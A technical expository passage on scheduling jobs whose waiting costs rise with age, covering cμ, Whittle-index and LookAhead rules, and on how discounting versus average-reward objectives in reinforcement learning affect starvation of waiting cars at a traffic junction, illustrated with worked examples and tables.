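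Rising costs make the problem much harder because the scheduler has to track the age of every job, as Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule*. The queue has no maximum length, so the state space is infinite-dimensional. Some earlier researchers avoided this by assuming that all jobs are present at the start, so the resulting rule doesn't use the arrival rate. Others made the cost depend on the number of jobs in a class instead of their ages.

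### From a list of ages to one age per class

Li and colleagues keep the original problem but assume that job sizes are exponentially distributed, so the time already spent on a job doesn't help predict how much longer it will take. They also assume that the scheduler doesn't know the sizes in advance.

Under these assumptions, the server should take the jobs within each class in order of arrival. We can model service with a timer for each class that runs only while the server works on that class. Whenever the timer rings, the job in service leaves. The order of service within the class then doesn't affect the departure times, only which job leaves at each one. As in Vasicek's theorem, a convex cost is therefore lowest when the oldest job goes first.

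The next assumption is that arrivals are Poisson, so the gaps between them are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1/λ. When the server finishes the oldest job in a class, the next job becomes the oldest, and its age is lower by the gap between the two arrivals. The oldest age therefore rises steadily with time and drops by a random gap at each completion. If it drops below zero, the class is empty, and the amount below zero is the time until the next arrival.

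Since the server takes jobs in order, every job that arrived after the oldest one is still waiting. If the oldest age is d, there are λd younger jobs on average, with ages spread evenly between 0 and d. The expected holding cost of the whole class is

r(d) = c(d) + λ ∫₀ᵈ c(x) dx,

where the first term is the cost of the oldest job and the second is the expected cost of the others. With c(x) = x, λ = 0.2 and an oldest age of 30, there are on average six younger jobs with a mean age of 15. The expected cost is 30 + 90 = 120.

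The theorem of Li and colleagues turns this into a restless bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses which of several processes, called arms, to work on. The problem is restless if the other arms keep changing in the meantime, as the ages of waiting jobs do. Here each class is an arm, its state is the age of its oldest job, and its cost is r(d). The theorem states that any non-decreasing index policy has the same long-run average cost in this bandit problem as in the original queue.

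An index policy gives each job a priority score that depends only on its class and age, and always serves the job with the highest score. The policy is non-decreasing if a job's score never falls as the job ages. Ties within a class go to the earlier arrival.

The restriction to index policies matters because r(d) replaces the actual younger jobs with an average, which is correct as long as the scheduler has not used their ages. If the scheduler served a class sooner when many jobs were waiting behind the oldest one, the average for a given d would no longer apply.

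When a learning agent observes only the oldest age in each class, these ages and the action determine the expected cost and the probabilities of the next oldest ages. The current oldest ages therefore meet the two conditions for replacing a history with a summary, and remembering past observations and actions would not help the agent choose better actions.

An index policy that sees only the oldest age in each class can still do worse than an agent that sees every age. Suppose jobs in one class become expensive at age 10, the server finishes three of them per unit of time, and the oldest has age 5. If that job is alone, the server can do other work for a while. If twenty more jobs arrived just after it, clearing the class will take about seven units of time and only five remain before the jobs start to become expensive, so there is a strong case for starting at once. An index policy has to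 treat the two queues alike because the oldest job has the same age in both.

### What happens without the assumptions

The reduction depends most on the gaps between arrivals being independent. If traffic comes in bursts, one short gap makes another more likely, and the number of jobs behind the oldest depends on whether that job arrived during a burst. Independent gaps with a different distribution would cause fewer problems, because the oldest age would still drop by an independent random amount at each completion. However, the formula for r(d) would change, and the time since a class became empty could help an agent predict the next arrival.

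Exponential job sizes justify serving each class in order of arrival. Li and colleagues point out that if the scheduler knows the sizes, taking the job with the least remaining work first can be better. If the sizes are unknown and not exponential, the state must also include the time already spent on each job. Li and colleagues think their method might extend to jobs that become more likely to finish the longer the server has worked on them, though the state would be more complex.

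The costs must also not fall with age. If they did, the newest job should go first, and we could infer little from the oldest age about which later jobs are still waiting.

A traffic signal only partly fits the model. A green light lets many cars through at a fairly regular pace, whereas the model has a single server that takes a random time to serve each job and can switch between jobs without any loss.

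### Rules that use the age

Van Mieghem's generalised cμ rule of 1995 extends the cμ rule in the simplest way. It gives a job the score

μc(d),

using the holding cost at its present age. Atar and Saha (2015), in *Optimality of the Generalized cμ Rule in the Moderate Deviation Regime*, study a version in which the cost and the score depend on queue lengths instead of ages. They use an exponential cost that gives extra weight to rare periods of severe congestion, and prove that the rule approaches the optimum as the system grows.

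Van Mieghem's optimality result also holds only in the limit where arrival and service rates grow without bound and the load, the share of time the server is busy, approaches 1. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, argue that the proof was incomplete. The 1995 paper states without proof a crucial step, that the scores of the different classes become equal in the limit. Its argument also concerns an idealised rule based on the total time each job will spend in the system, which a scheduler can't know in advance. Lee and colleagues prove the result for the rule based on ages, but they assume strongly convex accumulated costs, which excludes a cost that is zero before a deadline and constant after it.

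Li and colleagues instead derive a Whittle index, a standard way of finding good rules for restless bandits. They consider each class separately and suppose that the scheduler receives a payment for every moment it leaves the class unserved. The index at age d is the smallest payment that makes leaving it unserved worthwhile. A larger payment must never make serving the class more attractive, and they prove that this condition holds. The index is

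μ E[c(d + X)],

where X is exponentially distributed with rate μ − λ. The score thus depends on the expected cost at a later age, and the mean look-ahead, 1/(μ − λ), grows as the class's arrival rate approaches its service rate.

In van Mieghem's limit, μ − λ goes to infinity, so X shrinks to zero and the Whittle index becomes the generalised cμ score. With no arrivals, X has rate μ and the Whittle index matches an index Aalto derived for that case.

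### Acting before a deadline

*LookAhead* (Gurushankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a deadline. Class 1 jobs incur no cost until age 10 and a fixed cost per unit of time after that, while class 2 jobs incur a fixed cost per unit of time at every age. The server finishes class 1 jobs at rate 3 and class 2 jobs at rate 1, and 90% of arrivals are in class 1. If the cost per unit of time is 10 for a late class 1 job and 1 for a class 2 job, multiplying by the service rates gives a score of 30 for the late class 1 job and 1 for the class 2 job.

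Under the generalised cμ rule, a class 1 job scores 0 until age 10 and then jumps to 30. The server therefore turns to it only when it is already late, if any class 2 jobs are waiting. The Whittle index multiplies 30 by the probability that d + X is above 10, which gives

30 × e^(−(3 − λ₁)(10 − d))

before the deadline, where λ₁ is the arrival rate of class 1. At a load of 0.9, λ₁ is 2.025 and the scores are:

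| Age of class 1 job | Generalised cμ | Aalto's index | Whittle index | Any class 2 job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Below 0.01 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | Below 0.01 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.5 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 |

A class 1 job overtakes class 2 at age 10 under the generalised cμ rule, at about 8.9 under Aalto's index and at about 6.5 under the Whittle index. After that, only older class 1 jobs can delay it, and it needs a further 1.03 units of time on average. Because this time varies, a job that overtakes at age 8.9 still has a 33% chance of missing the deadline. At 6.5 the chance is 1 in 30, so the expected score is 30 × 1/30, which equals the score of a class 2 job.

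Overtaking earlier would reduce lateness further, but the extra delay to class 2 jobs would outweigh that benefit. As the load rises, each class 1 job waits behind more jobs of its own class, and the best age for overtaking falls from 8.9 at very low load to 5.7 at a load of 0.98.

Discounting delays the change of priority. Li and colleagues first derive their index for discounted costs, where it has the same form but a shorter average X. If future costs lose about 10% of their weight per unit of time, class 1 overtakes at about 7.3 instead of 6.5 in this example.

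### How far LookAhead is optimal

Gurushankar and colleagues prove that the Whittle index gives the best non-decreasing index policy, which they call LookAhead, when there are two classes and one has a constant holding cost. Their proof is the first optimality result for holding costs that rise with age, apart from results for limiting cases.

Their shorter proof assumes that class 2 jobs have a constant score. Every candidate policy then comes down to a single number, the age A at which class 1 overtakes. The server is never idle while jobs are waiting, so a conservation law applies:

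(λ₁/μ₁)E[T₁] + (λ₂/μ₂)E[T₂] = constant,

where T₁ and T₂ are the times jobs of each class spend in the system. Raising A makes class 1 jobs stay longer and class 2 jobs leave sooner. The effect on the total cost has the same sign as

μ₁E[c₁(A + X)] − μ₂c₂.

Since c₁ never falls with age, this difference changes sign at most once. The cost falls as A rises to the point where the difference is zero, then rises. If the difference is positive at A = 0, class 1 should always go first. A longer proof uses the bandit problem to cover class 2 scores that rise with age.

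"Optimal" therefore means best among policies that score each job by its own class and age. A policy that also used the number of jobs behind the oldest one might do better. Gurushankar and colleagues leave open how much better, if at all, and note that this would be hard to measure even in simulation because the fully optimal policy depends on so many variables.

When costs rise with waiting time in both classes, the Whittle index can do worse than the simpler generalised cμ rule. Li and colleagues give an example in which both classes have c(d) = d and the same service rate but different arrival rates. Serving all jobs in order of arrival is optimal, and the generalised cμ rule does this. The Whittle index instead favours the busier class. With μ = 3 and arrival rates of 2 and 0.5, the scores are 3(d + 1) for the busier class and 3(d + 0.4) for the other, so a job in the busier class goes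 ahead of one in the other class that arrived up to 0.6 units of time earlier.

### Simulation comparisons

Li and colleagues report that in hundreds of simulations their index had the lowest average cost or matched the best of the rules they tested. They compared it with order of arrival, fixed priorities, the generalised cμ rule and Aalto's index, and present four settings in detail:

| Holding costs | Result |
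|---|---|
| Class 1 has a deadline, class 2 a constant cost | Whittle index and fixed priority tie for best; Aalto's index beats generalised cμ |
| Both classes have deadlines | Whittle index narrowly ahead of Aalto's; generalised cμ clearly worse |
| One linear cost, one quadratic | Whittle index, Aalto's index and generalised cμ almost equal |
| Two linear costs, one quadratic | Whittle index best, then Aalto's, then generalised cμ |

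Serving in order of arrival performed poorly in all four. Looking ahead helps most when the cost jumps suddenly. With smooth polynomial costs, ranking by present cost gives much the same order as looking ahead, at least when costs are moderate.

Gurushankar and colleagues simulated the deadline example above. At a load of 0.9, LookAhead's average cost was 56% lower than that of the next best rule, Aalto's index. At a load of 0.95, it was 41% lower than that of fixed priority, the next best rule at that load. The advantage was consistent across ten simulated arrival sequences.

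In another test, the penalty for class 1 grew with the square of age. The generalised cμ rule and Aalto's index were more than 20% worse than LookAhead at high load. At loads of 0.95 and above, the best overtaking age was zero, so always serving class 1 first was optimal. The scheduler in a heavily loaded system may therefore not need ages, even though the penalty depends on them.

### When a model predicts the class

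A scheduler may not have access to a job's true class. Lee and colleagues consider content moderation, where a machine-learning model predicts each post's type before a human reviews it. The true class determines the review time and the cost of delay, but the scheduler has only the prediction.

A naive rule applies the generalised cμ score to the oldest job in each predicted class, as if every prediction were correct. Lee and colleagues propose the Pcμ rule, which corrects for prediction errors using the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model assigns each true class to each predicted class. The rule sets the cost for each predicted class to a weighted average of the true classes' costs.

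Suppose 10% of posts are urgent, and the model flags 90% of urgent posts and 10% of routine ones. Half of the flagged posts are then routine. If the penalty per minute is 10 for an urgent post at its present age and 1 for a routine one, the average for a flagged post is 5.5, but the naive rule uses 10. If review times are equal and the weights are the shares of each type, the naive rule gives flagged posts almost twice the priority they should have.

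Prediction errors also weaken the argument for keeping only the oldest age. Even if review times are exponential within each true class, a predicted class mixes posts that are quick to review with posts that are slow, so a post that has been under review for a long time is more likely to belong to a slow class. If each true class has its own arrival pattern, a post's arrival time is also a clue to its class. In that case, Lee and colleagues prove the Pcμ rule optimal only among policies that serve each predicted class in order of arrival. If all posts come from one common stream, they prove it optimal among all feasible policies. Both results apply in the heavy-traffic limit and assume that the scheduler knows the confusion matrix, the arrival and service rates and the cost functions.

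They also compared the Pcμ rule with deep Q-learning on a simulated moderation queue with ten classes, built from real online comments. The learned policies varied widely across 672 combinations of training settings, and the best had a significantly higher cost than the Pcμ rule. The comparison covers only one learning method, trained offline, and the Pcμ rule had the advantage of being given the system's parameters.

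## How discounting weakens a waiting penalty

Even if an agent observes how long each car has waited, discounting can lead it to leave a car waiting forever. Whether this happens depends on the discount factor and on whether the penalty keeps rising as the car waits.

### What a long wait costs

Seen from the moment of arrival, a wait of w steps under a flat charge of 1 per step costs

1 + γ + γ² + … + γʷ⁻¹ = (1 − γʷ)/(1 − γ).

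| Wait in steps | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 9.96 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.9997 | 63.4 | 95.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.996 | 632 | 1,000 |
| Never served | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |

Discounting makes a penalty level off even if the designer meant it to be proportional to the wait. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 per step, the first 100 steps add 63.4 to the discounted total, and the next 900 add only 36.6. A car that never gets a green light therefore receives less than twice the total penalty of one that waits 100 steps.

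However, the agent makes its decisions in the present, when a car's next step of waiting adds a penalty of 1 regardless of how long it has already waited. Discounting this flat penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer new arrivals to old ones, but it does limit how much the agent can gain by serving any car. Ending a wait now avoids a total discounted penalty of at most γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99.

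### When the agent never serves the car

Suppose the side road of the two-road junction holds a single car, and no other car arrives after it leaves. Giving it a green forgoes the 50 from the busy road once and saves a flat charge of 1 in every later step. Serving the car is worthwhile if

γ/(1 − γ) > 50,

which means that γ must be above 50/51, or about 0.980. With γ = 0.9, serving the car at once gives a return of 449 and never serving it gives 490. With γ = 0.99, the returns are 4,949 and 4,900.

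Serving the car one step later multiplies the net gain or loss by γ but doesn't change its sign, so the agent serves the car immediately or not at all. Showing the agent the car's age wouldn't change this.

In general, if serving the car gives up a reward of b once and the waiting penalty is c per step, the agent serves the car only if γ is above b/(b + c). A designer who wants to keep γ at 0.9 can raise the penalty instead, in this case to more than 5.56 per step. Time lost in changing the lights raises the threshold. If serving the car takes three steps in which the busy road yields no reward, the condition becomes γ³ > 50/51, so γ must be above 0.993 and the common choice of 0.99 is too low.

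This is compatible with the result of Singh and colleagues that discounted values, weighted by how often each situation occurs, rank policies in the same order as the average reward. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021) explain in *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs* that the weights depend on the policy. If the agent serves the car, it spends the long run at a junction with no car waiting, where the value is 50/(1 − γ). If it never does, the value is 49/(1 − γ). The weighted values therefore favour serving the car at every γ. But a discounting agent compares its options from its current state, with the car still waiting, and from there the one-off loss of 50 can outweigh the later gains.

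### Capped penalties and clipped rewards

A growing charge has the same weakness as a flat one if the designer caps it. Suppose the charge equals the car's age up to a cap K and then stays at K. Once the age reaches K, serving the car saves γK/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this is 45 for a cap of 5 and 54 for a cap of 6. Serving the single car forgoes 50, so the agent never serves it under the lower cap but eventually does under the higher one. A designer can introduce such a cap by accident, for example by limiting the age in the state and calculating the penalty from that limited age.

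Clipping restricts the reward in each step to a fixed range, usually to keep learning stable. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) note in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* that standard learning methods for Atari video games keep only the sign of each reward, so it becomes −1, 0 or 1. Clipping only the waiting penalty is the same as capping it. In both cases, if the penalty in each step is at most B, the discounted sum of all future penalties is at most B/(1 − γ).

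Clipping the total reward to its sign can weaken the penalty even more. In the single-car example, a green for the busy road earns 49 while the car waits and 50 after it has gone. Clipping turns both into 1, which removes the flat charge. A green for the side road still earns −1, so the agent never serves the car at any γ below 1. With the growing charge, a busy-road green earns 50 − d, which is clipped to 1 at every age d below 50, so the first 49 steps of waiting don't affect the reward.

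### A charge that keeps growing

If the charge is the car's age, with no cap, never serving a car of age d costs

d + γ(d + 1) + γ²(d + 2) + … = d/(1 − γ) + γ/(1 − γ)².

This is 10d + 90 for γ = 0.9. It grows without limit as d increases, so at some age it outweighs any fixed penalty for service, provided the agent can see the age.

Delaying the single car's service by one step saves 50(1 − γ), because the loss of 50 comes later, but adds γ(d + 1) in waiting charges. With γ = 0.9, the extra charges exceed the saving from age 5 onwards, so the agent serves the car at age 5, whereas under the flat charge with the same γ it never serves the car.

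At the original junction, a new car replaces each one that leaves. Let V be the best return from the moment a car arrives with age 0. Serving a car of age d now gives −d + γV. Serving it one step later gives

50 − d + γ[−(d + 1) + γV].

Serving now is at least as good when

d + 1 ≥ 50/γ − (1 − γ)V.

The agent serves the side road at the lowest age that meets this condition. If that age is A, the return is

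V = [50(1 − γᴬ)/(1 − γ) − (γ + 2γ² + … + Aγᴬ)] / (1 − γᴬ⁺¹).

The two formulas give these solutions:

| γ | Return V | 50/γ − (1 − γ)V | Age at service | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0 | 51.0 | 50 | 24.0 |
| 0.8 | 230.5 | 16.4 | 16 | 39.1 |
| 0.9 | 435.4 | 12.02 | 12 | 40.2 |
| 0.99 | 4,080.6 | 9.70 | 9 | 40.5 |

For γ = 0.9, serving at age 11 gives a return only 0.01 lower than serving at the optimal age. Serving at age 9, which is optimal for γ = 0.99, also gives the best average reward.

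With a growing penalty, discounting therefore delays service but doesn't prevent it. The delay is moderate unless γ is very low. At γ = 0.8, the car waits 16 steps instead of 9, and the average reward falls by less than 4%.

A learning agent may still struggle to learn the right age at which to serve a car if it relies on returns measured from the car's arrival. With γ = 0.8, the return from age 0 is 230.5 under the best rule and 230 if the side road is never served. At age 16, serving the car gives a return of 168, compared with 150 for never serving it. An agent that sees ages can act on this larger difference, but it has to encounter old cars during training.

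### How far ahead the agent looks

Raising γ is the obvious remedy for starvation under a flat charge. Researchers often describe γ by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. For γ near 1, the steps within this horizon carry about 63% of the total weight, so a wait of 100 steps adds up to a discounted penalty of 63.4 at γ = 0.99. The threshold of 50/51 in the single-car example corresponds to an effective horizon of 51 steps.

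The agent's horizon depends on the length of a step as much as on γ. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 500 seconds if a signal makes a decision every five seconds, but 100 seconds if it makes one every second. A designer who shortens the steps without raising γ therefore shortens the horizon too.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) tested ten discount factors, with horizons from 2 steps to infinity, on a task in which an agent collects 40 rewards on a grid. The best horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards lay close together in two clusters and about 32 when they were more scattered. Longer horizons also helped when there were fewer rewards. In a task with a large reward that disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps. The agents had full information about their position, so the differences did not come from partial observation.

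### The Blackwell discount factor

Raising γ can make the policy worse. In an example from *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023), one action earns 1 immediately, and another earns 6 after one step and loses 8 after two. The second action is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. An agent choosing between them therefore takes the first action, which is better in the long term, at γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.6, but takes the second at γ = 0.4. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the optimal choice can switch between two policies in this way any number of times as γ rises.

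*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that, in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the range of γ from 0 to 1 divides into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy. The optimal policy therefore stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. A policy that remains optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1 is called Blackwell-optimal, and it also has the best possible average reward.

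Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which the discounted optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. For any γ above it, solving the discounted problem also solves the average-reward problem. In the single-car example with the flat charge, the Blackwell discount factor is 50/51. At the original junction with the growing charge, it is about 0.976, since the agent serves the side road at age 9 for every γ above that. (A finite version of the junction needs a cap on age, but a high cap doesn't change the result.)

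This value is hard to find for a real system. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove a general upper bound based on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. They compare the values of two policies as functions of γ. The values are equal at roots of a polynomial that also has a root at 1. A theorem limits how close two roots of such a polynomial can be, which gives a minimum gap between 1 and the last switch.

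The bound applies to every finite problem with rational numbers, but it is extremely loose. For the single-car problem, which has two states, rewards of at most 50 and no randomness, it guarantees only that the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − 3.3 × 10⁻¹³. That corresponds to a horizon of about three trillion steps, but a horizon of 51 steps is enough.

*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) derives tighter bounds by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. But no general bound can be small, because some problems need a very long horizon. The paper cites examples with random transitions in which the required horizon grows like 2 to the power n/3, where n is the number of states. With 60 states, that is about a million steps. These are worst cases, and a waiting problem may need a far shorter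 horizon, as the junction does.

A designer without a model of the system can't calculate the threshold. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent usually doesn't know in advance.

### Learning with a discount factor near 1

A high γ makes the right policy optimal but also harder to learn. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) tested Q-learning on a choice between two loops. The first gives a reward of 5 every five steps, and the second gives 20 every ten. The second loop's average reward is twice as high, but the agent prefers the first if γ is below about 0.803. Q-learning settled on the first loop after 0.5 million steps with γ = 0.8, and on the second after 10.3 million steps with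 γ = 0.99.

Part of the problem is that the values become very large while the differences between actions stay small. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, use a standard decomposition of the discounted value of a state:

value = ρ/(1 − γ) + relative value of the state + error,

where ρ is the average reward and the error goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The first term is the same for every state when all states share one average reward, so it doesn't help the agent choose an action, but the agent still has to learn it. With ρ = 40.5 and γ = 0.99, as at the junction with the growing charge, this term is 4,050.

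In the single-car example, an error in the value estimates can cause starvation. With γ = 0.99, serving the car now is worth 4,949 and serving it one step later is worth 4,948.51. The difference is 0.49, about 0.01% of either value, so a very small error can make waiting look better. If the error persists, the agent waits at every step and never serves the car, although serving it at once is optimal.

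Schneckenreither found a similar problem in a simulated queue where an agent accepts or rejects arriving jobs. Accepting a job earns a reward, but longer queues have higher holding costs. The best policies earn an average of 30 per step, while Q-learning earned less than 0.5 with γ = 0.99 and still less with γ = 0.999. It rejected so many jobs that the average queue length was below 0.2. When he made the agent ignore small differences between estimated values, Q-learning with γ = 0.99 found a policy with the best average reward. This suggests that the discounted objective was adequate at γ = 0.99 and that errors in the value estimates caused the failure.

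Reward centering (Naik, Wan and colleagues) subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward, which removes the large common term without changing which policy is best at a given γ. With γ very close to 1, Q-learning with centering still performed well on a queueing problem where an agent controls access to servers, while ordinary Q-learning did much worse.

Centering was a less complete remedy in later tests on larger problems. Wan and colleagues ran several deep learning algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games, modified to run without the usual time limits. All performed poorly with large discount factors. Centering improved them considerably, but their long-term performance still fell as γ approached 1, so a designer who uses centering still has to tune γ.

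The discount factor at which performance starts to fall varies widely between tasks. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), a standard algorithm playing the game NetHack improved as γ rose to 0.9995, a horizon of 2,000 steps, but its performance collapsed above that. The paper suggests that the returns had become too variable to estimate well. The algorithm trained for eight billion steps, far more than most controllers for traffic lights or elevators are likely to get. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) also reports that larger discount factors covered the necessary horizon but made learning less stable.

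Samiei and colleagues propose learning the horizon instead of fixing it. Their agent keeps a separate set of value estimates for each of several discount factors, and a small network sets the weight of each. The agent adapted to three tasks in succession and collected nearly all the available reward. In the third task, however, the network gave more weight to unsuitable discount factors in five of the runs. They tested the method only on small grids with tables of values, so it is unclear how it would work for a controller with many waiting entities.

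### Reasons for discounting

Discounting keeps endless sums finite and allows fast algorithms to solve any problem with finitely many states and actions, without further assumptions. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that the average reward is harder to handle because a small change in the policy can change the average abruptly.

When data are limited, a lower γ can also help by reducing the variance of the estimates, because it gives less weight to distant rewards, which are the hardest to predict. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) cites this benefit but warns that lowering γ is not feasible when a task is long and rewards are rare. Rare rewards are less of a problem with a waiting penalty, which gives the agent feedback at every step. But if serving lowers the reward once and then reduces the waiting penalty slightly over many steps, the agent still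 needs a long horizon.

Sometimes the designer prefers earlier results. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to encourage an agent to finish sooner. In one of its examples, two policies always succeed and a third sometimes fails. Above a certain γ, the best policy is the faster of the two reliable ones, so discounting favours speed without lowering the success rate.

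Discounting can express a preference for prompt service if the agent earns a reward when it serves someone. A service reward of R after w steps is worth γʷR, so a wait of w steps loses

R(1 − γʷ).

With R = 1/(1 − γ), this equals the discounted sum of a flat charge. It levels off because an entity can't lose more than the full value of being served. That limit may be right for a data packet that becomes useless with age, but it underestimates the harm of a long wait for a patient whose condition worsens the longer treatment is delayed.

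Discounting also makes sense if the whole system might stop. Suppose a junction has a 1% chance of closing permanently after each step. The expected total of future rewards then equals the discounted total with γ = 0.99, and a penalty 1,000 steps away should count for very little because the junction will probably have closed by then. If the signal will run for years, the designer doesn't have this reason to ignore the penalty.

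## Average reward: what it repairs and what it leaves

If a signal will run for years, its designer can drop the discount factor and have the agent maximise the average reward, or gain. This removes the limit that discounting places on the penalty for a long wait. However, it doesn't help an agent that cannot observe accumulated waiting times, and a single long delay leaves the average unchanged.

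### The best age for service

With the growing charge at the two-road junction, suppose the agent gives the side road a green each time the car there reaches age τ. A cycle then has τ + 1 steps. The busy road earns 50 in τ of them, and the charges add up to τ(τ + 1)/2, so the average reward is

50τ/(τ + 1) − τ/2.

| Age at service, τ | Busy-road earnings per step | Charge per step | Average reward |
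|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.67 | 2.50 | 39.17 |
| 8 | 44.44 | 4.00 | 40.44 |
| 9 | 45.00 | 4.50 | 40.50 |
| 10 | 45.45 | 5.00 | 40.45 |
| 20 | 47.62 | 10.00 | 37.62 |
| 99 | 49.50 | 49.50 | 0 |

The derivative, 50/(τ + 1)² − 1/2, is zero at τ = 9. If a busy-road green earns b instead of 50, the best cycle has about √(2b) steps, so quadrupling the reward doubles the cycle length. If the side-road car never gets a green, the average reward falls without limit.

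### Relative values

The average reward ranks whole policies but doesn't tell the agent which action to take at a given age. For that, the agent needs the relative value of each state, which is the total amount by which later rewards exceed the average:

h(s) = E[(R₁ − ρ) + (R₂ − ρ) + …].

In a repeating cycle this sum goes up and down for ever, so theorists use the average of its running totals. Only differences between states affect decisions, so we can set h(0) = 0. The best policy satisfies the average-reward Bellman equation,

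ρ + h(s) = max over a of E[r + h(s′)],

which has no discount factor. At the junction it becomes

ρ + h(d) = max{50 − d + h(d + 1), −d + h(0)},

where the first option is a green for the busy road and the second a green for the side road. The solution has ρ = 40.5 and these relative values:

| Age | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative value | 0 | −18 | −32 | −42 | −48 | −49.5 | −50.5 |

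Serving the side road gives up 50 now and makes the next age 0 instead of d + 1, so it is worthwhile once h(d + 1) is below −50, which first happens at d = 9. As γ approaches 1, the service condition from the discounted problem approaches d + 1 ≥ 50 − 40.5 = 9.5, which also first holds at d = 9.

### Learning the average and the values together

R-learning, which Schwartz proposed in 1993, estimates ρ and the relative value Q(s, a) of each action at the same time. Raeis, Tizghadam and Leon-Garcia (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Admission Control in Delay-sensitive Service Systems*, use a version with these steps:

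1. In state s, take an action a, usually the one with the highest Q.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Calculate the error δ = r − ρ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).
4. Add αδ to Q(s, a), where α is a small learning rate.
5. If a was the action with the highest Q, add βδ to ρ, where β is another small rate.

Suppose the side-road car has age 3 and the agent gives the busy road a green and receives a reward of 47. The current estimates are 38 for ρ, −25 for this action and −32 for the best action at age 4. The error is 47 − 38 − 32 + 25 = 2. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the action's value rises to −24.8 and ρ to 38.02. With the correct values of 40.5, −25.5 and −32, the error would be zero.

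Step 5 skips random exploratory actions so that ρ describes the policy the agent would follow without them. Xu and colleagues drop this restriction when they combine R-learning with a neural network, because it discards much of the experience from early training. They also calculate the update to ρ with a slower-changing copy of the network, which makes training more stable.

Relative value iteration (RVI) Q-learning, a later alternative to R-learning, subtracts the value of a fixed reference state instead of an estimate of ρ. Xu and colleagues compared deep versions of both methods on a simulated network of 8 sensors and 24 users, where the controller had to balance the sensors' energy use against the age of the information each user held. Over 30 runs with different reference states, RVI Q-learning's results varied greatly with the state chosen. The R-learning version was much steadier,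 with a mean of −36.59 and a standard deviation of 0.19 over its last ten evaluations. Both methods maximise the average reward, so the comparison provides no evidence about discounting.

Another approach is to guess ρ and check the guess. In *Optimal Nudging*, Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson (2015) subtract a fixed guess from the reward at every step, solve the resulting problem with any ordinary method, and then choose the next guess to narrow the range of possible values as much as they can. At the two-road junction, the best policy leaves a surplus of 5 per cycle when the guess is 40, which is too low, and a deficit of 5 when the guess is 41, which is too high. The best cycle breaks even at 40.5.

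Reward centering, the method of Naik, Wan and colleagues, has the same error as R-learning except that γ multiplies the value of the next state:

δ = r − ρ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

With γ = 1, this is R-learning. With γ below 1, centring makes the values easier to learn but doesn't make a short-sighted agent look further ahead. With γ = 0.9 and a flat charge, an agent with centred rewards still never serves a single side-road car.

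### Ranking policies when the agent cannot represent them all

Naik and colleagues object to discounting in endless tasks on more basic grounds. A policy is optimal in the discounted sense if no other policy has a higher return from any state. Such a policy exists when the agent stores a separate choice for every state. Large problems require function approximation, which replaces those separate choices with a compact formula such as a neural network, and the agent may not be able to represent the optimal policy. Among the policies it can represent, one may be better than another from some states and worse from others.

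Suppose a simple controller at the two-road junction has only two settings. It can serve the side road from age 5 or from age 20. With the growing charge and γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| Setting | Return from age 0 | Return from age 15 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve from age 5 | 415.0 | 358.5 | 39.2 |
| Serve from age 20 | 429.0 | 352.2 | 37.6 |

Neither setting has the higher return from both ages, but the first has the higher average reward.

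A designer could combine the discounted returns by giving each state a weight. Naik and colleagues argue against using only the starting state, because a controller that runs for ever may never return to it. If the weights are the shares of time the policy itself spends in each state, the ranking is the same as by average reward, as Singh and colleagues proved. To see why, draw the first state from the policy's long-run distribution. The next state then has the same distribution, so the expected return J satisfies

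J = ρ + γJ, which gives J = ρ/(1 − γ).

Under the first setting, ages 0 to 5 are equally common, and their returns average 391.7, or 39.17/0.1. Under the second, the returns at ages 0 to 20 average 376.2. The first setting therefore ranks higher, as it does by average reward, although the second has the higher return from age 0.

Q-learning doesn't maximise this weighted return, because it compares actions from the current state. Naik and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer average reward for endless tasks, but they don't rule out using discounting in an algorithm that maximises average reward.

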